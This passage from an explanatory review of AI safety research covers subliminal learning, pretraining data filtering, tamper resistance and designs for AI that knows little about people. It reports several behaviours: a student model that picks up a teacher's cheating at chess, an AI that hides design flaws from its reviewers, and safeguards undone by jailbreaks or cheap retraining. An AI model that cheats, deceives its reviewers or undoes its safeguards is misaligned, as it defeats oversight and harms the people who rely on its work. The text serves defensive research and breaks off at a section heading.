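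Two replies have since shown that the effect doesn't require LoRA. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) point out that Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate for every rank. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and low ranks need larger steps. With the rate tuned separately for each rank, the effect was strongest at the lowest rank and declined steadily as rank increased. After training on about 26,000 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 correction named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. But with 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transmitted the preference strongly.

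The other reply, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* by Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), also found the effect with full fine-tuning, in a very small model. The researchers also tested the shared starting point. They compared students with controls trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The table shows how many students named the animal with a higher probability than every control did, and the median rise in that probability among those students.

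| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 |

All of these shares were higher than chance would explain. So a shared starting point makes the effect much stronger, but it is not necessary. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only models that share a starting point.

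The claim that LoRA causes subliminal learning therefore looks wrong, although LoRA makes the effect much easier to produce with a modest amount of data. The finding about prompts still stands, because Feng and colleagues tested their students under the same standard instructions as in training and didn't check whether the preference survives a change of prompt.

Researchers also disagree about how to prevent subliminal learning. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a penalty for drifting from the original model early in training greatly reduced the effect. Kitkana and Arora tried the same method on their digit network, but accuracy fell only from 55% to 49%. Feng and colleagues found that several other penalties for changing the model made hidden preferences transfer more strongly, so a developer can't assume that training is safer when it changes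 the model less.

The effect is not limited to simple, harmless preferences such as a fondness for owls. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters, then had it answer ordinary requests unrelated to counting. They removed any answers with words related to counting or spelling. A student trained on the remaining answers improved its letter counting from 27% to 60%. In another test, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on that teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. A third student, trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at computer chess, tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% before training.

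In all three tests, teacher and student came from the same model. Some results also needed more than the teacher's text. Dubiński and colleagues could pass on an arbitrary mathematical function only when the student's training data included the probabilities the teacher had assigned to possible next words. But the letter-counting student trained on text alone.

### What a filter cannot find by reading

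A filter that judges documents one at a time can miss information that exists only across many of them. Suppose an owl-loving teacher model writes a certain number 1.2% of the time, where the unaltered model would write it 1% of the time. No single sequence would look odd, but among 100,000 numbers, that number would appear about 1,200 times instead of 1,000, a difference more than six times what chance would typically produce. An auditor with a sample from the unaltered model could detect this difference, but wouldn't know whether it reflected a love of owls or something worse. Frequencies like these were enough to carry 40% to 92% of the preference in Tang and colleagues' Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in their OLMo models, so the order of the numbers or the prompts they followed must also have mattered there.

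Reading the training data more carefully can sometimes help. Feng and colleagues describe a related effect, *phantom transfer*, in which the teacher answers ordinary questions in words and a model filters out answers that hint at the teacher's preference. Students still picked up the preference, even those from other model families. But later checks found faint traces of it in the remaining answers that people and models could often spot. More careful reading would not help in the same way with number sequences, because they have no such content to find.

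When facts are scattered, it is hard to know how much to delete. To hide Paris, a developer would have to remove its distances to other cities as well as its name, and those distances have harmless uses. Treutlein and colleagues did not try to find the fewest hints a model needs, so a developer can't learn from their study when to stop deleting.

Developers can also choose data by where it came from. They know which model wrote their synthetic data, and they can avoid training a student model on the output of a closely related model that behaves badly, even if the text looks clean. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that using an unrelated teacher would greatly weaken the effect without ruling it out. Choosing by source is harder with text from the web, where developers often can't tell whether a model wrote a page, or which one did.

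## Does leaving material out of training keep a skill out of the model?

Leaving a subject out of training makes a model worse at it. In small experimental models, careful filtering has lowered test scores on the subject to about the level of guessing. Developers have published much less about leading models, and the clearest comparison, on hacking, shows a modest effect.

### Why developers filter

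Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, or blocking its dangerous answers, doesn't remove the underlying knowledge from the model. A user may get around either safeguard with a cleverly worded prompt, known as a *jailbreak*, and anyone who has the model's parameters can train it to stop refusing. Rathi and Radford (2026) conclude in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that capabilities acquired in pretraining are extremely hard to remove.

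No prompt can extract knowledge that a model never learned. This matters most for *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer can't screen requests or take the model back. But filtering has to happen before the most expensive part of training, so a developer who later finds a mistake in the filter must either accept it or pay to repeat much of the training.

### How a filter works

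A corpus contains too many documents for people to read, so developers use a *classifier*, usually a small model that scores each document for how dangerous it looks. They remove everything that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more dangerous documents but also more harmless ones.

Two numbers describe this trade-off: *recall*, the share of dangerous documents that the filter catches, and *precision*, the share of removed documents that are dangerous. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a filter for hazardous biology with a recall of 98% but a precision of only 44%, which removed over 8% of the training data. At those rates, a filter that removed 80,000 documents from a corpus of a million would take out about 35,000 dangerous documents and 45,000 harmless ones, and would miss about 700 dangerous ones.

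Larger models learn more from each example, so those 700 documents could matter more as models grow. Removing them is difficult because a dangerous passage may appear in an otherwise harmless document. Some documents also can't be classified as either dangerous or harmless, since the same virology paper might help someone make a vaccine or a weapon.

### Anthropic's experiment

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested a filter that removes material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the full data and one on the filtered data, and topped up the filtered set so that both models saw the same number of examples.

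The researchers first compared six kinds of classifier. They had no labelled documents, so they used a language model to write dangerous and harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, was best at telling these apart, but running it over a whole corpus would have cost too much. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, did almost as well. The researchers also tried using the two together, but a model trained on the data filtered this way did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this happened because real documents differ too much from the invented ones. A developer therefore can't rely on a classifier's test score and has to train a model on the filtered data to see what the filter does.

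Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The model showed no significant loss in general knowledge, ordinary science, code or prose. Results in mathematics were noisier.

The drop looks small because the unfiltered model knew so little. If a model either knows an answer or picks one of the four options at random, these scores mean it knew about 12% of the answers without the filter and 8% with it. This is decent evidence that a filter can reduce the targeted knowledge without removing much else, but it doesn't show how the same filter would affect a model that would otherwise know most of the answers.

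### Removing words instead of documents

When only one paragraph of a document is unwanted, deleting the whole document wastes the rest of it, but keeping the document leaves that paragraph in the training data. Rathi and Radford point to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some French from French quoted on English web pages. They therefore tried filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents.

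The researchers only had the resources to train models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, which were too weak to show any dangerous skill. They instead tried to remove knowledge of medicine, as a harmless stand-in, while keeping knowledge of the closely related subject of biology. They used two methods. In *loss masking*, the model still reads the medical tokens but is not trained to predict them. *Removal* also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it.

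The researchers labelled tokens in context because words like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computing, so a list of medical words would not have been enough. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal numbers into features that people can often describe in words. They found 600 medical features in one of Google's Gemma models and marked every token that strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the marks to neighbouring tokens, so that all of "insert the catheter" would count as medical. Labelling a whole corpus this way was too slow, so they trained a classifier with 224 million parameters to imitate the labels.

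Filtering tokens beat filtering documents throughout. For the same loss of medical ability, it did less damage to biology. The headline result is a *compute slowdown* of more than 7,000 for token removal at the largest size, compared with about 30 for document filtering. The slowdown is

(compute used to train the filtered model) ÷ (compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well).

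So an unfiltered model could match the filtered one on medical text with less than a 7,000th of the training compute.

The 7,000-fold ratio is less dramatic than it sounds, because prediction improves slowly as compute grows. If every tenfold increase in compute cut the prediction error by a tenth, a 7,000-fold increase would cut it by only a third. The exact ratio is also uncertain. Compute normally grows with the square of a model's size in experiments like this one, so the largest model used roughly 900 times as much as the smallest. A ratio of 7,000 therefore seems to rely on extending the trend to models smaller than any the researchers trained. It also doesn't measure how much work it would take to teach the filtered model medicine later.

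Other tests confirm that the effect was large. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, slightly worse than the unfiltered model in biology, and not noticeably worse in other subjects. The token-filtered models also did poorly when they answered health questions in their own words. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and a language model used as a judge rated their answers at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's.

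As with racist text, a model might need to know about a subject to handle it properly. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse health questions and answer all others. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and still answered the others. The document-filtered model refused other questions almost as often as health questions. The researchers think the token-filtered model only had to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Making that distinction wouldn't help with racism, which people can express in ordinary words.

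When the researchers flipped some of the classifier's training labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold until the filter removes nearly everything medical and a good deal of other material. A large enough model can still learn the other subjects from what is left, although it performs somewhat worse on all of them. The classifier worked nearly as well when trained on labels for whole sentences or documents, which are much easier to get.

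The slowdown grew with model size, which is encouraging, but leading models now have over a thousand times as many parameters as the largest one in this study. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses. They also point out that their classifier identifies text *about* medicine, whereas a developer wants to remove text that *improves* a dangerous skill. The two overlap heavily for medicine but may overlap less for other skills.

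### Keeping a subject where it can be deleted

A filtered model has the same gaps for everyone, including a vaccine researcher with a good reason to ask. Training a second, unfiltered model for trusted users would roughly double the cost. Some researchers instead let the model learn the subject but confine that knowledge to parameters the developer can delete.

Shilov and colleagues reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. When the model trains on text labelled as biology, for example, only the reserved parameters change. The researchers switch off these parameters for some of the text labelled as other subjects, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. All other text trains the whole network. After training, the researchers can keep the reserved parameters or set them to zero to remove the model's knowledge of biology.

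They tried this on English Wikipedia with a model of 254 million parameters. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another without the biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science articles. At the same level of general ability, the model with its reserved part deleted was worse at biology than both filtered models. The method took about 5% to 6% more computing.

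The main advantage over filtering is that missing labels do less harm. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove its Spanish, but left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the part of the model reserved for Spanish, the remaining ability was about what an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens of Spanish, less than 1% of the unlabelled text. Once the reserved part had started to specialise in Spanish, most of what the model learned from the unlabelled text was stored there too. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

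*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a less common programming language. Each subject has its own module, which the developer can switch on or off, so a single training run yields 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data. When half of the training data had no labels, deleting the module worked better than filtering.

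Training a small LoRA add-on for each subject on top of a filtered model is simpler and did about as well in the main tests. But unlike the modules, the add-ons interfered with one another when the researchers switched on several at once.

Roland and colleagues measured how well their models predicted text, not whether the models could carry out a task. They also note that larger models still had more knowledge of a deleted subject than smaller ones, though the larger models fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used the method in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

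A developer who publishes a model has to delete the module first, since anyone who downloads the full version gets the module too. The full version would still exist on the company's computers, where someone might steal it. *DETER* (2026) tests a way to avoid keeping such a module, by repeatedly suppressing the subject throughout the network during pretraining, but the developer then has no full version to offer trusted users.

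### Removing hacking from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters. During development, the company had noticed that the model kept getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot attributed some of this skill to security material in the general data for *mid-training*, a stage that follows pretraining. It attributed the rest to security tasks in *reinforcement learning*, where a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scores well. Moonshot removed the security material and the security tasks but kept general coding tasks.

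Moonshot compared a model trained with some material left out to a version trained without those cuts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores on the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
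| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

Whether the cuts succeeded depends on their purpose. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot as aiming not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By Moonshot's own figures, the cuts served that aim, because the uncut version would have beaten DeepSeek's model and the released one does not. But they did little to keep hacking skill away from people who download the model.

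The comparison does not fully test filtering. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so the model presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. Filtering the whole corpus from the start might have had a larger effect.

Even so, hacking is probably harder to filter out than factual knowledge. A model that has never read the dose of a particular drug will have trouble working it out from general principles. Finding a flaw in a program is more like ordinary debugging, because the model has to read the code, work out how it handles unexpected input, try something and learn from the failure. It can learn these skills from ordinary programming data, which no developer wants to remove. Moonshot's test supplies the program's source code and a short hint, so the model needs to remember very little. Reinforcement learning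 also lets a model discover methods through its own attempts, which filtering text doesn't prevent.

The experiments don't prove this explanation, because the medicine and hacking studies used models of very different sizes, made their cuts at different stages and measured different things. Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity among their removable subjects, but tested whether their models could predict the text of cybersecurity research papers. A model could do badly at that and still be good at finding bugs. Biology may have the same problem to some degree. Anthropic concedes that some dual-use skills may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

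### What other developers disclose

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists pretraining data filtering as one of five current safeguards, along with further training after pretraining, monitoring, access control and evaluations before release. Rathi and Radford report that most leading developers do some basic filtering, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Published comparisons of a model with and without the filter are much less common, and Maier calls Moonshot's comparison rare.

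Developers who say they filter their data for safety can mean many things. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The company removed duplicate text, personal data and sexual content from its training data, but left filters for specific harms to future models. Beam scored 61% on a test of laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, the highest of the 13 open models the company compared. A score of 31% would beat the median expert. The company still rates the biological risk from releasing Beam as limited, partly because comparable open models already exist.

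Moonshot also judged its model against what other companies had released, which is a reasonable way to estimate what difference one release makes. But if every company uses this standard, each can truthfully report that it added little risk while the skill available to anyone who downloads a model keeps rising.

### Could a filter remove persuasion?

In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, the law professor Skladany calls on lawmakers to ban research in behavioural economics and neuroscience from training data, so that chatbots cannot use it to manipulate consumers and voters. The ban would cover findings such as loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. He argues that checking outputs may miss subtle manipulation spread over many conversations, and that reviewing a dataset in advance is simpler. Companies would document what they had left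 out and disclose random samples of their data, and hackers could earn bounties for showing that a model had learned the banned material. Some specialised medical and educational systems would be exempt.

Skladany accepts that an AI might work out human weaknesses from the way people talk to each other, but says this is no reason not to try restricting the data. The objection seems stronger than he allows. People were good at manipulating each other long before anyone studied it scientifically, and novels, advertisements and political speeches are full of examples. A filter that removed every paper on loss aversion would leave them in. Chatbots can also learn to flatter from training that rewards answers people like, even if their training data includes no psychology. Persuasion therefore looks even harder to filter out than hacking.

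The ban would also make a chatbot worse at warning shoppers about sales tricks, because it would know nothing of this research. Researchers could test the proposal on a small scale by training one model with the research and one without, as Chen and colleagues did for weapons, and then measuring how well each model changes people's minds.

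## How long does the gap last once a model is public?

The gap lasts until somebody retrains the model on the missing material. Researchers estimate that the computing costs under $100 for filtered models with a few billion parameters, so getting the material is often the bigger obstacle. Even so, filtering has held up much better than safeguards that developers add after training.

Once a model is public, its developer can't recall it or stop people from retraining it. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, halting downloads can still slow the model's spread, but a few minutes and dozens of training examples are enough to undo the safeguards that developers add by fine-tuning.

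*Tamper resistance* is the effort it takes to undo a safeguard by changing a model's parameters. Researchers measure it by retraining the model on the subject it is not supposed to know and recording how fast its scores rise. A filtered model's scores should rise slowly, since it has to learn the subject from scratch.

### A filter that withstood 10,000 training steps

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on a larger scale than anyone had before. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to know as little as possible about biology relevant to weapons.

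The filter had two stages. In the first, a simple program flagged every document in the corpus that contained at least two key terms from a list, which a language model had drawn up from 24,453 documents on the subject. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two and needed no further check. A classifier could then check the flagged documents and put back those that only looked dangerous. Because it checked so few documents, the classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

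The strong filter removed every document the word list caught, without using the classifier. This was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version used the classifier in the final stage and removed 5.0% of the documents there. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once, so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

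To test what the models knew, the researchers started from a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer got 46% of these right, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second test, in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others.

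On the second test, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They scored lower on multiple choice than the unfiltered model, but *circuit breaking*, a safeguard that disrupts a finished model's processing of dangerous text, lowered scores further. Filtering caused no noticeable loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

The researchers then retrained the models on 305 million tokens about the forbidden subject, over 10,000 parameter updates. They report that the filtered models resisted this retraining throughout, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after training. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles made circuit breaking fail but taught the filtered models nothing about the subject. This is good evidence that circuit breaking had only hidden the knowledge and that filtering had largely kept it out.

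*Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, which led the research, concludes that hiding knowledge can plausibly work only when people use the model through a service its developer monitors.

Adding false information did not help. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the dangerous documents with errors, then trained their models on the results, hoping to make the truth harder to learn. The models often scored higher on tests of dangerous knowledge afterwards. The researchers suspect that the biology-like text helped the models guess answers.

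O'Brien and colleagues do not claim that 10,000 steps is a lot of training. The 305 million tokens equaled only 0.06% of the model's original training data, and a person who can run a hundred steps can usually run thousands. The models were also weak. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original multiple-choice questions, which is not far above the score from always picking the longest answer.

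### When the missing facts are in the prompt

Putting text in a model's context can also supply what a filter removed, without retraining. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the model's context. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Models with circuit breaking often failed even then, so the two safeguards complement each other. No combination of the safeguards worked when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the text.

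Current models can read far more than an abstract. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro has a context window of one million tokens, roughly the length of ten novels, and agents with search tools can look for the text themselves.

It is less clear how much this adds to the danger. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find a document with a search tool could also read it without the model. That is more reassuring for a clear set of instructions than for a difficult research paper, which a capable model could explain or combine with others.

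For a model that stays on its developer's computers, the same weakness can be useful. The developer could train one filtered model for everyone and give verified researchers access to a separate library of the missing papers. A vaccine researcher could then get help without the developer having to train a second model.

### The price in computing

The number of training steps is a poor guide to what it costs to undo a safeguard, so later researchers worked out a price. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) did this for a different kind of model, the protein language model, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. A protein language model reads proteins as strings of letters, one for each amino acid, and learns by guessing missing letters. Biologists use these models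 to predict how a mutation will change a protein, and developers usually publish the parameters.

The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on data with and without viral proteins. Their widest filter removed 4.8% of the data. This filter made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly changed their predictions about other proteins.

The effect of filtering grew with model size. One test measured how closely a model's predictions about mutations matched laboratory results, with 1 meaning a perfect match in ranking. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered version but only 0.071 for a version trained without viral proteins. Filtering therefore removed nearly two thirds of the benefit of a larger model on viral proteins. On other proteins, both versions gained about 0.23.

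Retraining on the excluded proteins restored the ability. The table shows how much computing it took to match the unfiltered model at guessing missing letters. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Maiwald and colleagues calculated the price for the largest model, assuming $4 an hour for a leading AI chip, and the other prices are based on the same rate.

| Parameters | Computing, in exaFLOPs | Price |
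|---|---|---|
| 35 million or fewer | under 0.04 | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | about $1 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | about $14 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

The retrained models became slightly worse at other proteins, but this loss was more than ten times smaller than the gain on viral ones.

Because the price rises with size, Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. We can't tell from the table how soon. Retraining a model with 300 billion parameters would cost about $8,000 if the price grew in proportion to the number of parameters, and about $800,000 if it grew with the square of that number. The price increase from 150 million to 650 million parameters was closer to the square, and the increase at the next size up was closer to proportional. The researchers trained only one model of each kind at each size, so either increase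 could be misleading.

Maiwald and colleagues also estimated the cost of reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance*. One of the paper's long retraining runs would have taken about ten hours on a single chip, or $50 at $5 an hour, and they conclude that anyone with suitable data could reverse the filter for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues describe the same models as still resistant at the end of that run, so $50 might not restore everything the filter removed. But a somewhat higher cost seems unlikely to stop anyone serious about reversing it.

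### The same model, written differently

A test of resistance can also give different results for two models that behave identically. 12 can be written as 3 × 4 or 2 × 6, but adding 1 to the first factor gives 16 in one case and 18 in the other. Similarly, two sets of parameters can produce the same answers but respond differently to training.

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to the models from *Deep Ignorance*. They rewrote the filtered model to learn faster and the unfiltered one to learn more slowly, without changing either model's answers. They then retrained all the versions for 293 steps. The table gives averages over three runs. "New questions" are ones the researchers left out of the retraining.

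| Model | Correct on retraining questions | Correct on new questions | Steps to reach 60% on retraining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as published | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as published | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

The last row is the strongest evidence against the usual way of measuring resistance. This model was trained on everything the filter removed, yet it appeared more resistant than the filtered one. A developer could therefore do well on a resistance test without removing any knowledge. Somebody else could then rewrite the parameters again, so any guarantee has to hold for the version that learns fastest.

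Filtering may still have had some effect. The rewritten filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one on the questions used in retraining, but a model can do well on those by memorising answers. On new questions, rewriting reduced the gap from 14.7 points to 6.0. Scores varied by about 5 points between runs of the rewritten model, so three runs are too few to tell whether the remaining gap is real. The test was also less than 3% as long as O'Brien and colleagues' and doesn't show what happens later.

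In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues call the resistance found in *Deep Ignorance* simply an artefact of how the researchers had written down the model. Their evidence supports the more modest claim they make in their discussion, that removing information cannot by itself guarantee resistance, though filtering may still be useful.

They also prove that claim with a very small example. Suppose that an input x is always 1 or −1 and that the right answer is x itself. A model answers ax, and a starts at 0. Its answer is then always 0, which reveals nothing about the right one. Its error is

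½(a − 1)²,

and the slope of this at a = 0 is −1. A single training step of size 1 therefore moves a to 1, and the model is right every time. It contained no information about the answers, but it was in a very good position to learn them.

A language model trained without dangerous virology may be in a similar position, since it was still trained on a lot of ordinary biology. How quickly it could learn the dangerous material depends on how close the two subjects are, and a test of what it knows at release won't measure that speed.

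### Making the subject harder to learn

Filtering removes a subject from a model's training data, but it doesn't make the subject harder to learn later. *DETER* tried to make it harder by training models to predict medical text badly, with medicine again standing in for a dangerous subject. The researchers removed the most medical fifth of the corpus. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed text.

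They then retrained each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model of the same size did. The table shows how many tokens this took, in millions.

| Parameters | Filtering documents | Filtering tokens | Filtering and unlearning | *DETER* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
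| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, suppression during pretraining multiplied the amount of text needed to close the gap by more than 20, compared with about 1.5 for unlearning after pretraining. Suppression hardly reduced the model's general ability, though the model lost some knowledge of biology, less than with token filtering or unlearning.

The amounts are still tiny. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of one novel, so the filter held out for one novel and the stronger method for about twenty. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the most resistant model needed

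6 × 1.03 billion × 2.09 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations.

At the price Maiwald and colleagues use, this computing costs about four cents. *DETER* acknowledges that these amounts are small in absolute terms, about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data.

A model can also predict medical papers well without knowing medicine well. When the researchers continued retraining well past this point, the suppressed model still did worse than the filtered one on medical questions. The full ability may therefore take longer to return than the table suggests.

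With document filtering alone, the larger language models needed slightly less text to catch up, while the larger models in the protein study needed more. Catching up took more computation in both cases because a larger model needs more of it to process each token. None of these experiments used a language model close to the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has more than 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

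### Data and skill

If computing is so cheap, a filter can protect a public model only when retraining is difficult for some other reason. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle may be getting good data. The dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, according to their creators. Material on how to cause real harm could be harder to collect, since it would take expertise to recognise and few experts would help. Nobody has measured how much of it a person would need to retrain a model.

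The size of this obstacle depends on the subject. The price in the protein study leaves out the cost of finding data, which is reasonable because most of the relevant sequences are already in public databases. Medical papers are also easy to get. A filter may therefore give lasting protection where the missing material is secret or scattered, but very little where anyone can download it.

Encouragingly, Maiwald and colleagues found that removing only some families of viruses from the data made the models worse at those families but left them about as good at the others. The models evidently couldn't make up for the missing families by learning from the rest. If that holds for new and more dangerous data, keeping such data out of public databases would protect future models as well as those already filtered.

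Skill is becoming less of an obstacle. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that a person with no background in biology used a coding agent to retrain a filtered biological model in one weekend, for about $760. She had worked as an AI engineer, so this doesn't show that a complete beginner could do it. The model improved on the sequences it was retrained on, but its improvement on others was not statistically significant. The researchers consider the risk from this model low because better models for the purpose are already public.

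The main comparison in *Deep Ignorance* still holds, because Rosati and colleagues compared filtered models with unfiltered ones, not with models that had safeguards added later. Those safeguards probably have the same weakness. In a single run on a small model that had been through unlearning, rewriting the parameters cut relearning from 280 steps to 25. Filtering is still the better starting point for an open-weight model, but a developer can't treat 10,000 steps of resistance as a guarantee, because that result comes from particular models under a particular test.

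Technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute gave their best guess that careful selection of training data and audits with full access to the model matter most for open-weight models. Such an audit can include retraining the model before release on the subject that was filtered out, to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. If the retrained model is too dangerous to publish, filtering alone does not make the original safe to publish, unless the developer has good reason to think nobody else can get the data.

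## Can leaving material out of training change how a model behaves?

Removing text about AI from the training data made a small language model choose harmful actions less often on a written test. Adding text about well-behaved AI worked much better on the same test. Larger models have sometimes kept the benefit of such added text through later training and sometimes lost it.

Developers filter out material about a skill so that the model can't do something, but when they filter to change behavior, they want a model that doesn't do it, whether or not it could. A model may know how to blackmail an engineer and never do so, and one that has never read about blackmail might still come up with the idea.

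### Early plans for an AI that knows little about people

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom used the word "stunting" for deliberately limiting an advanced AI's abilities, for instance by restricting its information. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of the chapter that covers stunting, notes that enough stunting to make a system safe may also make it useless, and that a strong AI may infer a lot from very little information.

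In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) made a case for withholding information about people. Their first argument is that an AI's work is easier to check if the AI doesn't know about the people checking it. Suppose a city asks an AI to design its transit system, and human reviewers judge the result. If the AI knows about transit but not about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also knows what reviewers like, it may produce a design that only looks good.

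Suppose, for illustration, that half of the AI's designs are good and that reviewers approve all of those. If they also approve a tenth of the bad ones, 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05) = 91% of approved designs are good. If the AI has learned to hide flaws and reviewers approve nine tenths of the bad designs, the figure drops to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.45) = 53%, barely better than the 50% expected with no review.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worried that a bug that reversed an AI's goal would do more harm if the goal concerned human welfare than if it concerned puzzles, and that a system that models people accurately needs only a small change to become one that manipulates them. They raised the possibility that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

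In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a similar plan called "STEM AI". Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect its internal workings to check that it wasn't modeling anything else. The system might help to cure diseases without having learned much about how to deceive people.

The obvious drawback is that such a system would also understand human wishes poorly. Somebody would have to tell the transit designer that passengers hate waiting in the rain, along with everything else people take for granted. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that it is hard to see how to specify such tasks without a system that learns what people want.

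Keeping information about people out of the data would also be difficult. Even puzzles contain hints about whoever designed them, and the experiments on subliminal learning showed that lists of numbers can pass on a model's preferences. A system that learns from human supervisors' feedback also learns about the supervisors. Hubinger pointed out that STEM AI couldn't help with alignment research, because that involves thinking about people, and that its inventions might make it easier for others to build dangerous AI.

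Language models are almost the opposite of what this plan calls for, because people wrote most of their training data. Recent experiments have tried a much narrower restriction, removing only text about AI.

### The first test of self-fulfilling misalignment

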